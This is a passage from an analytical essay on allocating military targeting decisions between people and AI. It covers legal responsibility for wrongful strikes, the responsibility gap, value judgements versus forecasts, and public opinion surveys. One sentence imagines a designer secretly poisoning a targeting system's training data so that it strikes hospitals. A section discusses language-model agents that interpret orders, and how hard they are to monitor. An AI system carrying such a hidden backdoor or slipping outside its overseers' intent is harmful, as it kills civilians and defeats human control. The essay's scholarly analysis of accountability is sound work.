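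The Minab strike shows a problem with allocating tasks by verifiability: a target can be easy to check and still go unchecked. In *When Intelligence Fails*, the legal analyst Joseph Orenstein (2026) called the school's civilian character visible, documented and verifiable. A planner would have rated the target as easy to check and might have given it to a machine for that reason, but nobody made the necessary check. The strike also exposes a gap in Cummings's scheme. Cummings considered Tomahawks ready for certification for use against fixed, mapped buildings, but the failure occurred at the strategic layer, where the target remained approved after the facts behind the approval had changed.

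A force should ask when somebody last checked an output, and give every certification an expiry date. Software could enforce this by refusing to release coordinates for a fixed site without a photograph from the past 90 days. Fitts and colleagues wanted the same kind of safeguard for air traffic controllers. Commanders would probably insist on an override. If it worked for only one target at a time, somebody would at least have to look at each site's entry before waiving the photograph requirement.

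### Whether low verifiability favours people

A person's judgement may be no easier to check than a machine's output, so being unable to check the output may not be a good reason to have a person decide instead. If an officer says that an approaching aircraft "felt wrong", a reviewer has nothing to look up. Other officers can question that officer, but people also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they decided something, and Fok and Weld's argument applies to those accounts as much as to a machine's explanations.

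Even when nobody can check an answer in advance, people may know how often its source has been right, as with a weather forecast. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, but they show that a force can measure which is more accurate, provided that testers know what each object is. If the machine has the better record on similar cases, the difficulty of checking each answer is no reason to prefer the person.

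For some tasks, such as judging what a pilot would have done, there isn't even a track record, because the truth never comes out. In these tasks, low verifiability means only that nobody has shown whether the machine or the person is better. The machine is easier to study, though. Testers can give it the same case a thousand times and change one detail, such as the aircraft's height, to see what alters its answer. They can't do this with an officer, who would remember the case after a few attempts.

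High verifiability doesn't secure a human role either, because software can compare a plan with its fuel, range and airspace limits faster than a navigator can, and it doesn't get bored. A person adds most where a check is possible but needs access or information that the software lacks. This is true even when the person is the worse decision-maker. A patrol that can see children in a yard can correct an error that appears in every database, even if its soldiers are worse than the software at recognising an arms store. A force can prepare for such checks before an operation by timing them, planting errors to see how many the checkers catch, and tracing each checker's data to their source.

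## Who answers in law for the decision

When a wrong strike gets past every check, victims and courts want to know who is responsible. A machine can't stand trial, so many people conclude that a person must make each decision to attack. This would be a constitutive reason for human involvement, since it would apply even if the machine were more accurate. Its strength depends on what the law requires and on whether approving a strike gives a person real control over it.

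### Four forms of responsibility

The law provides four main ways to hold somebody responsible for a wrong strike, and each requires proof of different things.

| Form | Who answers | What somebody must show |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation |
| Individual criminal liability | Anyone who committed, ordered or assisted the crime | Intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness |
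| Command responsibility | A superior | Effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, actual knowledge or reason to know, and a failure to prevent or punish |
| Military discipline | A service member | Disobedience, or neglect of a duty |

Autonomous weapons affect state responsibility less than any other form of legal responsibility. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out. States have even paid for acts they never authorised. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) gives the example of Robert Bales, a US soldier who left base without permission and murdered Afghan villagers. The United States compensated those affected, although states usually make such payments without admitting legal fault. Enforcement is weak because the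 law of war has no binding forum of its own, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026).

Individual criminal liability is much harder to establish. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. For the crime of attacking civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, where the accused knew civilians might be hit and went ahead. Negligence, such as failing to test a weapon properly, is generally not enough for a war crime.

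The standard of fault a court applies could decide a case. Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. A court that accepts recklessness could convict the general, but the ICC, which has looked for near certainty about the outcome, might not.

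Published error rates could make such cases even harder. If the weapon misidentifies 4% of its targets, any one strike will probably be sound, but 100 strikes have a 98% chance of including at least one mistake. It is unclear whether a general who knows that error rate counts as knowing that civilians will die. Courts have had little occasion to consider the question because, as Bo noted in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

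An honest mistake about a target is usually not a crime, however many people it kills. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* explains that the law almost always defines war crimes involving targeting by the attacker's conduct rather than the result. This is largely why JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* predicted no convictions for the strike on the Minab school, even though it called the strike unlawful.

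Command responsibility has a lower threshold. Under the ICC's rules, a military commander is liable for crimes that they "should have known" about. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to extend this to machines by treating them as "digital subordinates". A commander who failed to have the software properly tested would then be treated like one who failed to train the troops. Coco objects that the doctrine applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and a machine can't commit one because it has no criminal intent. A commander can still be liable for soldiers who misuse the machine.

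Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders. This would put pressure on people who can prevent errors early. But a procurement officer who bought the software three years ago has no power to stop today's strike, and the law singles out commanders because they have effective control.

Military discipline covers many mistakes that criminal courts don't punish. US military law, for example, allows punishment for neglecting a duty that the service member should have known about. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. S. Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, cites an account in which 12 of the 16 people involved lost commands or received reprimands, counselling or retraining. They included a general, the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground. Médecins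 Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible but never got an answer.

### What Article 57 requires of an attacker

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the care that attackers must take. The United States and Israel haven't ratified the treaty, but lawyers widely regard its main precautions as binding on every state. In the outline by the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, attackers must:

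- verify that the target is a lawful one
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses
- refrain from attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian losses
- cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it
- warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances don't permit it
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, when there is a choice

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during all military operations. Most of these duties are limited to what is feasible, so a state whose staff did everything feasible may have complied even if they hit the wrong building.

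The duties to verify, choose and refrain fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Several delegations at the treaty conference disliked that phrase, including Switzerland, which feared that it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations nevertheless wanted a single provision that also covered close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide alone. According to a contribution to a roundtable published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), these duties fall in practice on people who have both the authority and the ability to take precautions.

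Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a person to judge each attack. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, says it doesn't. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis that either a person or a machine could complete, and thinks machines may one day do it better. Those who plan or decide on an attack would then include whoever orders the weapon into battle. Jensen thinks the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best that is humanly possible.

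The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must themselves make judgements that depend on the context, and that AI systems must leave them able to do so. Governments are divided on human control. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control over the choice of targets. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be an end in itself.

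The ICRC's position would require a force to keep a person's judgement in the attack even when the machine's would be better. On Jensen's reading, Article 57 gives no reason to prefer the person when the machine is more accurate, and may even favour using the machine.

Legal responsibility depends in large part on what counts as one attack. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition, can circle for up to nine hours over an area a person has chosen and then strike enemy radars that match its settings. If launching it is the attack, one judgement at launch may be enough. But if each strike is a separate attack, a person or a machine has to make another judgement hours later, when civilians may have arrived.

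Article 57 imposes duties on people, but it doesn't specify how often they must make a judgement. The most plausible reading is that a person can't hand the duty over to a machine, but can sometimes fulfil it at deployment if they have good reason to expect that the facts will hold until the weapon strikes. The facts could hold for nine hours for a radar in an empty desert, but only minutes for a vehicle on a market street. According to IIHL, precautions normally continue until the attack is carried out, and sometimes during it. If nobody can contact the weapon after launch, either the weapon must be able to call off the strike itself or the person must choose a place and time where the strike is very unlikely to need calling off.

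### The responsibility gap

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that they create a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could control or foresee what caused it.
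2. An autonomous weapon may do something that neither its designer nor the commander who used it could control or foresee.
3. So neither of them is responsible for the harm that results.
4. The weapon isn't responsible either, since it can't be blamed or punished in any meaningful way.
5. So nobody is responsible.
6. Killing in war is permissible only if somebody can be held responsible for it.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

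Most replies dispute the third step. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander controls whether the weapon is activated, and can foresee that it may make errors even without knowing which. Leveringhaus argues that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon knowingly impose a risk on everyone near it, so it would be odd to say they bear no responsibility for the damage.

These replies work better against careless commanders than careful ones. If a commander knows the weapon gets 40% of its targets wrong and uses it in a town anyway, they are responsible for the deaths, whichever house it hits. But suppose the weapon is wrong 2% of the time, the soldiers it replaces are wrong 5% of the time, and the commander has read the tests and kept the weapon away from villages. The commander can foresee about 20 wrong strikes in 1,000 but has chosen the option that kills fewer civilians.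 They should have to explain that choice, but it would be unfair to punish them for it. *Warfare* (2026) raises the same worry about blaming the original decision-maker for a machine's unpredictable actions.

But this gap exists without machines too. Heller has pointed out that soldiers who make honest mistakes commit no war crime either, so the gap should count against autonomous weapons only if they make it larger. Suppose that soldiers carry out 50 wrong strikes in 1,000 and that somebody acted criminally in two of them. If machines carry out 20 wrong strikes in 1,000 and nobody acted criminally in any of them, the share of wrong strikes that nobody answers for in court rises from 96% to 100%, but the number falls from 48 to 20.

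Bo replies that nobody should be content with the existing gap, and quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can avoid feeling responsible. The analyst thinks the commander forced a low estimate of casualties, and the commander thinks the intelligence was bad. Software gives people something else to blame. This is a good reason to reform how armed forces investigate mistakes, but the problem exists with or without autonomous weapons, and it wouldn't by itself justify accepting 30 more wrong strikes.

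AI can also seem to create an accountability gap where there is none. In late 2023, Israel used an AI audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Scharf and Bazzy cite the case as an example of how AI complicates accountability. But the warnings came from people and concerned the expected damage. A court would not need to know how the software found Biari to ask whether the officers considered that damage proportionate.

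Designers can be liable in some cases. Someone who secretly alters a targeting system's training data so that it strikes hospitals is using the weapon much as if they had pulled the trigger, and Coco would treat them as the direct perpetrator. A designer can also be liable for helping someone else commit a crime, even if they helped years earlier and from far away. But if nobody went on to commit a crime, the designer did not assist one. In ordinary cases, so many programmers, testers and officers share the work that it is also hard to single one out.

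Scholars have suggested several ways to close what remains of the gap. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold those who design, deploy or supervise a system collectively liable if they were aware of foreseeable harm. Gabriel Hallevy would go further and hold some machines criminally liable, as the law does with corporations. Coco rejects punishing machines because they can't suffer or feel guilt. Most states take a similar view. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines.

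Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for harm from autonomous weapons, because often no individual had criminal intent. This would suit the case of a careful commander better than a criminal charge. It would compensate the victims' families and give the state a financial reason to buy better weapons, without sending anyone to prison for a reasonable choice.

The state and reckless individuals are still answerable in law, so the gap in responsibility is mainly that no one is criminally liable when a carefully deployed machine causes harm. Putting a less accurate person in charge of each strike would not close that gap, because that person's honest mistakes would also go unpunished.

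### The moral crumple zone

The law can also fail in the opposite way, by blaming somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for operators in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operators take the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and the organisation that built it. In the aviation cases Elish studied, automation had taken over more and more of the flying, but people still held the pilots responsible for accidents.

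Devitt applies this to armed forces, which tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples" who killed on purpose or "mad apples" who lost their judgement. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent soldiers in a system that leaves them no realistic way to act well. These soldiers may also blame themselves for deaths they could hardly have prevented, and suffer lasting psychological harm.

Devitt's main civilian example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the year before, and had turned down safety settings that produced too many false alarms. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the operator but not against Uber. There was some basis for blaming the operator,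 who was looking at a phone and could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber had given one person the kind of long, uneventful monitoring task that Fitts and colleagues thought people did badly.

According to Devitt, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they were free to make it, knew the situation, and were able to act on their judgement. An officer can formally approve a strike without meeting any of these conditions. Bo quotes a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. Lavender's error margin was as high as 10%, according to Scharf and Bazzy, and checking the target's sex can't reveal that the software has picked the wrong man. The Israeli military has said that its analysts examine each target independently.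 If the source's account is accurate, a person formally approved these targets but used almost no judgement in doing so.

### Matching authority with responsibility

Engineers recognise this as a problem of function allocation. In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett distinguished authority, which belongs to whoever carries out a function, from responsibility, which belongs to whoever must account for the outcome. When a machine has the authority and a person has the responsibility, the person has to monitor the machine to avoid answering for its mistakes. A designer who leaves out this extra monitoring underestimates the work involved.

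Designers should either give the person responsible for a function enough time, information and power to supervise it, or move the responsibility to somebody who has them. The law of precautions similarly places duties on people with authority and practical ability.

Punishment also works better when authority and responsibility match. A commander who may lose a career over a badly tested weapon has a reason to demand better tests. Threatening an operator who can't tell a machine's good proposals from its bad ones won't improve the proposals. The operator may instead reject more of them at random, or collect evidence that the machine was to blame.

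### Two rules applied to one wrongful strike

Suppose software monitors a valley for rocket launchers and selects vehicles for drones to strike. It makes fewer mistakes than the officers who used to choose the targets. Then it misidentifies a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a launcher, and the strike kills three farmers.

One possible rule requires a named person to approve each action. A captain approved this strike, along with most of the 480 proposals that arrived during an eight-hour shift, an average of one a minute. The captain saw a blurred image and a confidence score of 96%, and couldn't order another drone pass. The colonel in charge demanded a written explanation for every refusal, but not for approvals.

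The record shows that the captain approved the strike, but the captain neither intended to kill civilians nor knew that the lorry was harmless, so a war crimes conviction is very unlikely. The easiest response is to reprimand the captain for carelessness, but the next captain will then face the same 480 proposals. The colonel's decisions about the pace of work and the penalty for refusing did more to cause the deaths than the captain's approval, but they don't appear in the record of the strike.

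Under the other rule, a named person sets the limits within which the machine may act and is legally responsible for them. Here the colonel allowed strikes only in this valley, for six hours, on vehicles carrying launch tubes, and never within 500 metres of a house. After ten strikes, the software had to stop until the colonel had reviewed the results.

If the strike was within these limits, investigators can ask why the colonel thought the limits were safe. If the colonel had a test report showing that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes, and knew that farmers were laying pipes that month, the colonel was at least negligent and perhaps reckless. If nobody could reasonably have known, the colonel must still explain the decision but deserves no punishment, and the state should compensate the families.

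If the lorry was 300 metres from a house, the software broke its limits. The investigators should then turn to the people who tested and certified it. The colonel answers for that failure only if there were signs that the limits didn't work, such as an earlier breach.

The limits rule follows a well-known standard for human control proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires, among other things, that the outcome be traceable to a person who understood what the system could do. But a colonel who allows strikes on "hostile vehicles" across a whole province for a month has hardly set any limits. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* also warns that a longer gap between the authorisation and the strike makes it easier for a commander to deny knowing what the system would do.

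The two rules also affect accuracy differently. A captain who approves each strike may cancel sound ones and delay the rest. Under the limits rule, the machine still chooses among the vehicles, so the force keeps most of its accuracy. The law requires somebody who can answer for the decision, but that person doesn't have to be the best at making it. The colonel can therefore adopt limits that software has recommended, much as generals already answer for analyses they couldn't have done themselves.

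This makes legal responsibility a defensible reason to involve a person, as long as the loss of accuracy is small. That reason would be much harder to defend if involving a person led to many more mistaken strikes, since the extra victims would gain little from somebody being open to blame for their deaths.

### The records, time and powers that each rule needs

Under either rule, a person can sign for a decision they don't control. To prevent this, the force has to give that person the records, time and powers needed to control it.

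| | A person approves each action | A person sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Records | What the approver saw, for how long, and any warnings or missing data | The limits, the reasons for them, the test results known at the time, and every breach |
| Time | Enough to check each proposal | Enough to study the tests and the area beforehand, and to review results |
| Powers | To refuse without penalty, ask for more information, and hold the strike | To narrow the limits, stop the system, and refuse to use it |

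The records matter because courts judge what people knew when they acted, and the damage alone seldom shows that. Many of the records will be secret, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive classified information. Without such a body, a state that knew who authorised a strike could tell its public nothing about it.

A force can calculate before an operation how much time the checks will take. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one captain can complete 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 480 proposals require ten captains. A force that has only one captain can slow the software down or use the limits rule instead. It shouldn't keep the single captain and call the result human approval. For a ship's missile defences, the limits rule is usually the only realistic choice.

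Powers are harder to verify, because an officer may have a right to refuse that nobody dares to use. Devitt suggests asking operators when they felt free to apply their own judgement and able to act on it. Such interviews can reveal pressure that doesn't appear in the written rules, but people can feel in control when they aren't. A useful second test is to plant errors in some of the proposals sent for approval. If a captain approves the false proposals as often as the sound ones, the approval is only a formality.

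Under pressure, a force will be tempted to let the queue of proposals grow and to shorten the checks. Software can limit this by holding any proposal that nobody has had time to check and by suspending strikes when the colonel's six hours run out. An officer who takes over before then should have to read the limits and accept or change them before the system continues, because otherwise the new officer would be answering for somebody else's decision.

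## Decisions that turn on values rather than facts

A colonel who bans strikes within 500 metres of a house can consult test reports on how often the software confuses irrigation pipes with launch tubes. The colonel must also decide how much risk to the people in the house is acceptable, which testing can't determine. This suggests another way to divide the work, in which machines forecast what will happen and people decide what matters. This division could last however accurate machines become, because even an exact forecast of how many people a strike will kill doesn't settle whether to carry it out.

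### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economic terms to distinguish prediction from judgement. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a tank as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgement means specifying how good or bad each outcome would be. If software predicts an 80% chance that a building holds weapons, deciding that destroying them is worth a 20% risk of hitting a shelter is a judgement.

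They expect cheaper prediction to make judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. A force that gets 1,000 predictions a day instead of ten has more occasions to decide what to do about them. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, therefore concluded that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. In the earlier essay they sorted military tasks by the available data and the difficulty of the judgement:

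| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined judgement | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Only the difference between the rows concerns values. The columns concern how well a machine can predict. That half of the scheme therefore allocates tasks by capability, and the boundary between the columns will move as machines learn to work with less data.

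Soldiers often use "judgement" to mean both working out what is true and deciding what to do about it. In 2009 Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, authorised fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was there. Two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) still argues that people should make the lethal decisions in close combat, because machines compute but don't judge. One example is a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, working out which is true is a prediction, and the 2009 mistake was an error of prediction. The values criterion applies only to the next step, deciding whether to shoot if the child is 70% likely to be planting a bomb, so it gives no reason to leave the predictions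 to a person.

### Forecasts and values in a proportionality assessment

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) retells a dilemma described by a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at US soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. Suppose software makes the following forecasts and everyone accepts them.

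| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Expected deaths among the soldiers | Chance of stopping the fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Enter | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Over many such cases, somebody could compare these numbers with what happened. But they don't pick an option. For that, a commander must decide how much stopping the fighters is worth (V, measured in civilian deaths) and how much a soldier's death counts compared with a civilian's (w). The value of an option is then

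(chance of stopping the fighters × V) − civilian deaths − (w × soldiers' deaths).

| Commander's values | Strike | Enter | Withdraw | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 3, w = 1 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0 | Enter |
| V = 3, w = 2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0 | Strike |
| V = 1, w = 1 | −1.05 | −0.4 | 0 | Withdraw |

Three commanders with the same forecasts choose three different actions, and they would still disagree if a better machine made the same numbers more reliable. New facts might lead them to agree. If a drone shows that the building contains only the fighters, all three will choose the strike.

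The legal rule of proportionality covers only part of this choice, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. The expected deaths are a forecast, and so is much of the advantage, such as whether the platoon could then reach the next village. Whether two deaths are "excessive" for that gain is a value choice, and the law has no formula for comparing the two. Attitudes to risk also matter, because two expected deaths could mean two certain deaths or a 10% chance of killing 20 people, and no forecast can show whether those are equally bad.

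### Asaro's argument about authority

Goldfarb and Lindsay leave judgments about the value of outcomes to people largely because they think machines are of little help with them. That reason would disappear if machines also became good at weighing lives and aims. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of a campaign group for robot arms control, gives a reason that would still hold. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force to a machine, even one that is "measurably better than human performance".

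Asaro's argument relies on a comparison with courts. Due process gives people the right to question a rule and whether it fits their case, and to have other people consider the answer. A program that replaced the judges would take away this right even if it reached the same verdicts. Asaro thinks the law of war likewise requires people to deliberate rather than calculate a correct answer, because the values in a proportionality assessment aren't fixed until somebody weighs them. Authority to use force also passes down the chain of command from one responsible person to the next, and each superior must oversee the subordinate. On this view, a machine can't receive that authority because it can't take on responsibility, so a person must make an informed decision about each use of lethal force. That decision is part of what makes the force legitimate, rather than a check for errors.

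To limit the accuracy lost when a person decides, Asaro proposes that the more accurate machine advise that person. Remote control also keeps operators out of danger, so the alternative to an autonomous weapon needn't be the terrified recruit in Heller's comparison. But if a person overrules good advice about who is a civilian, more civilians will die. Leaving the decision to people does little harm only if they defer to the machine on facts and depart from it on values.

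The comparison with courts is also weaker than it looks, because a defendant gets a hearing, but a soldier under artillery fire can't contest the decision, whoever made it. Using a machine also doesn't always mean giving it authority. A commander who sets a timer to fire the guns at midnight has still decided on the barrage. Asaro accepts that mines and automatic defences blur the line, and suggests that a treaty could exempt some systems, such as missile defences. That exemption is easy to defend because missiles have nobody on board, but the same reason wouldn't cover a system that also shoots at crewed aircraft.

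### The dignity of the person targeted

According to the argument from dignity, killing someone is compatible with their dignity only if somebody has recognised that a human life is at stake and found sufficient reason to end it. A machine matches sensor data to a pattern, so its victim dies without anyone having considered them. On this view, that wrongs even a correctly identified enemy soldier whom the law allows the force to kill. Asaro similarly argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants requires considering the lives at stake as well as sorting people accurately.

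Civilians near the fighting may not want this respect if it puts them at greater risk. Suppose soldiers would kill 50 civilians in a town and machines would kill 20. No resident knows in advance who will die, so each faces a 60% lower risk of death with the machines, and many might gladly give up a soldier's consideration for that. A defender of dignity can reply that some treatment is wrong even if the victims accept it, but it would be strange to insist on a form of respect that most of the people it is meant to honour would refuse. The argument from dignity is stronger for enemy soldiers, because a machine's greater accuracy doesn't spare them. A person might also spare an enemy whom the law would let them kill, such as a soldier asleep in a trench, although a force could program a machine to hold fire in such cases too.

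Killing by people at a distance may respect dignity no better than killing by autonomous weapons. An artillery crew that fires at coordinates 20 km away doesn't see the people it kills. If that is acceptable, it must be because somebody considered beforehand that people would die and judged their deaths justified. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area can do the same. Dignity is therefore a good reason for a person to deliberate seriously about killing, but that doesn't mean they must do so before each shot.

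### Setting values in advance

People may not need to be involved during the operation if they can deliberate in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when somebody can state precisely which action to take under which conditions, a machine can apply that judgement to any number of cases. Some medical diagnoses, for example, lead straight to a treatment. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think most combat decisions are more like that.

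Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO would let machines carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but not make any themselves. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that somebody made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship is a less clear case, as is an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They admit that the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one is not sharp and depends on how freely the machine can interpret its orders. Deciding early gives people more time to think but less information, so the researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and adjusting them at the last minute.

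Language models weaken the objection that values are too complicated to specify, because they can apply a general instruction to situations that nobody listed. But a force's aims also change. If ceasefire talks begin at noon, a bridge that was worth heavy losses in the morning may not be worth one life. Someone with authority has to decide the force's new aims, and the earlier instruction should be suspended until they do.

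### A machine that predicts the commander

Suppose a machine could predict perfectly what a conscientious commander would decide about any strike, given all the facts and a week to think. The real commander has two minutes and has hardly slept, and in 100 of 1,000 cases makes a choice that they would reject after a week's thought. The machine's decisions would then follow the commander's values more closely than the commander's own decisions would.

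Predicting a decision isn't the same as making it, and that difference could still matter. Replacing an election with a perfect forecast of every vote would still wrong the voters, who have a right to choose their government. But a commander has no personal right to decide who dies. Commanders hold that authority on behalf of a state, for the state's purposes. A conscientious commander who knew about the 100 mistakes would probably want the machine to decide most of the cases.

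But the machine can't settle which commander it should predict. The three commanders at the apartment building could all be conscientious, yet perfectly predicting each one would lead to a different action. Averaging their judgments or taking a majority vote would also be a value choice. People with authority over the force therefore have to choose the standard and be able to change it when they see its results. If the machine then applies that standard better than they could, the need for value judgments isn't by itself a reason to put a person in charge of each strike.

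### Agents that interpret orders

Setting the standard achieves little if the machine doesn't apply it as people intended. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that this is much harder to ensure with agents built on language models. Such an agent plans its own steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, stores earlier results and continues until it has reached its goal. Given an order to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", in Davidovic's example, the agent divides it into smaller goals, such as surveillance and interception, and reorders them when a new radar track appears. It also determines which sensors to rely on and when to request human input. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", although Davidovic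 says it is unclear how far such uses have progressed.

Each of these steps can contain a value choice. For example, the order doesn't specify how much danger to airliners the commander will accept, so the agent has to assume a level. Davidovic concludes that a person who approves the final strike may contribute nothing of substance, and compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the charge better than the prosecutor's signature does. Davidovic also doubts that people could monitor such agents in real time, and notes that a second agent assigned to monitor them would also have to make interpretations.

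The prosecutor example shows that badly chosen evidence can make an approval worthless. But human staff also interpret orders and choose what a general sees, and few people conclude that generals decide nothing. A force can measure how much influence the commander has by running the same scenario twice, telling the agent the second time that the commander cares three times as much about civilian harm, and checking whether its proposals change accordingly. If they don't, the commander's values aren't affecting the outcome. Armies also ask subordinates to explain an order back in their own words, and an agent could do this too, listing the assumptions it made where the order gave no instructions. Davidovic recommends keeping some controls entirely outside the language model, which would suit a fixed limit such as a no-strike area.

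### What people in nine countries accept

The officials who choose the standard act on behalf of a public that may have its own views. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, conducted from late January to early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses were lethal, and both the lethal and non-lethal uses ranged from decision support to full autonomy. The autonomous lethal use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives the average answers to four of these questions.

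| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
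| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous lethal system had the lowest average of the six uses in every country, but that average was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. This is hard to reconcile with the strong agreement in the last column. The question described a defensive system and didn't mention civilians, and some respondents may think that people keep control by deciding when to switch it on. The averages may also overstate support, because across the survey, people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the six uses. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they couldn't assess any of them.

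Public support is evidence of legitimacy, in the sense that people accept what their armed forces do in their name. A government that wants its forces to act on the public's values has reason to take it seriously. But it isn't evidence that a practice is morally right, because majorities have approved of grave wrongs and nobody asked the people the weapons might kill. The questions also left out error rates, so the answers don't show whether people would insist on human control if it led to more deaths. Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support, which suggests that many respondents were judging AI in general more than its use in war.

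### Whether staff can separate values from forecasts

When staff can separate value choices from factual forecasts, people can make the value choices with little loss of accuracy, because the machine still makes the forecasts. Staff can tell the two apart by asking whether two officers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree. The US think tank CNAS (2017) similarly recommended numerical forecasts and a separate system for rating how good or bad the outcomes would be.

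According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among about 2,000 security officials, these officials rarely state their uncertainty explicitly, and their intuitions are "overwhelmingly overconfident". If an analyst calls a building "probably clear", the commander can't tell whether that means a 95% chance that it is clear, or a 60% chance combined with an unspoken view that the target is worth the risk.

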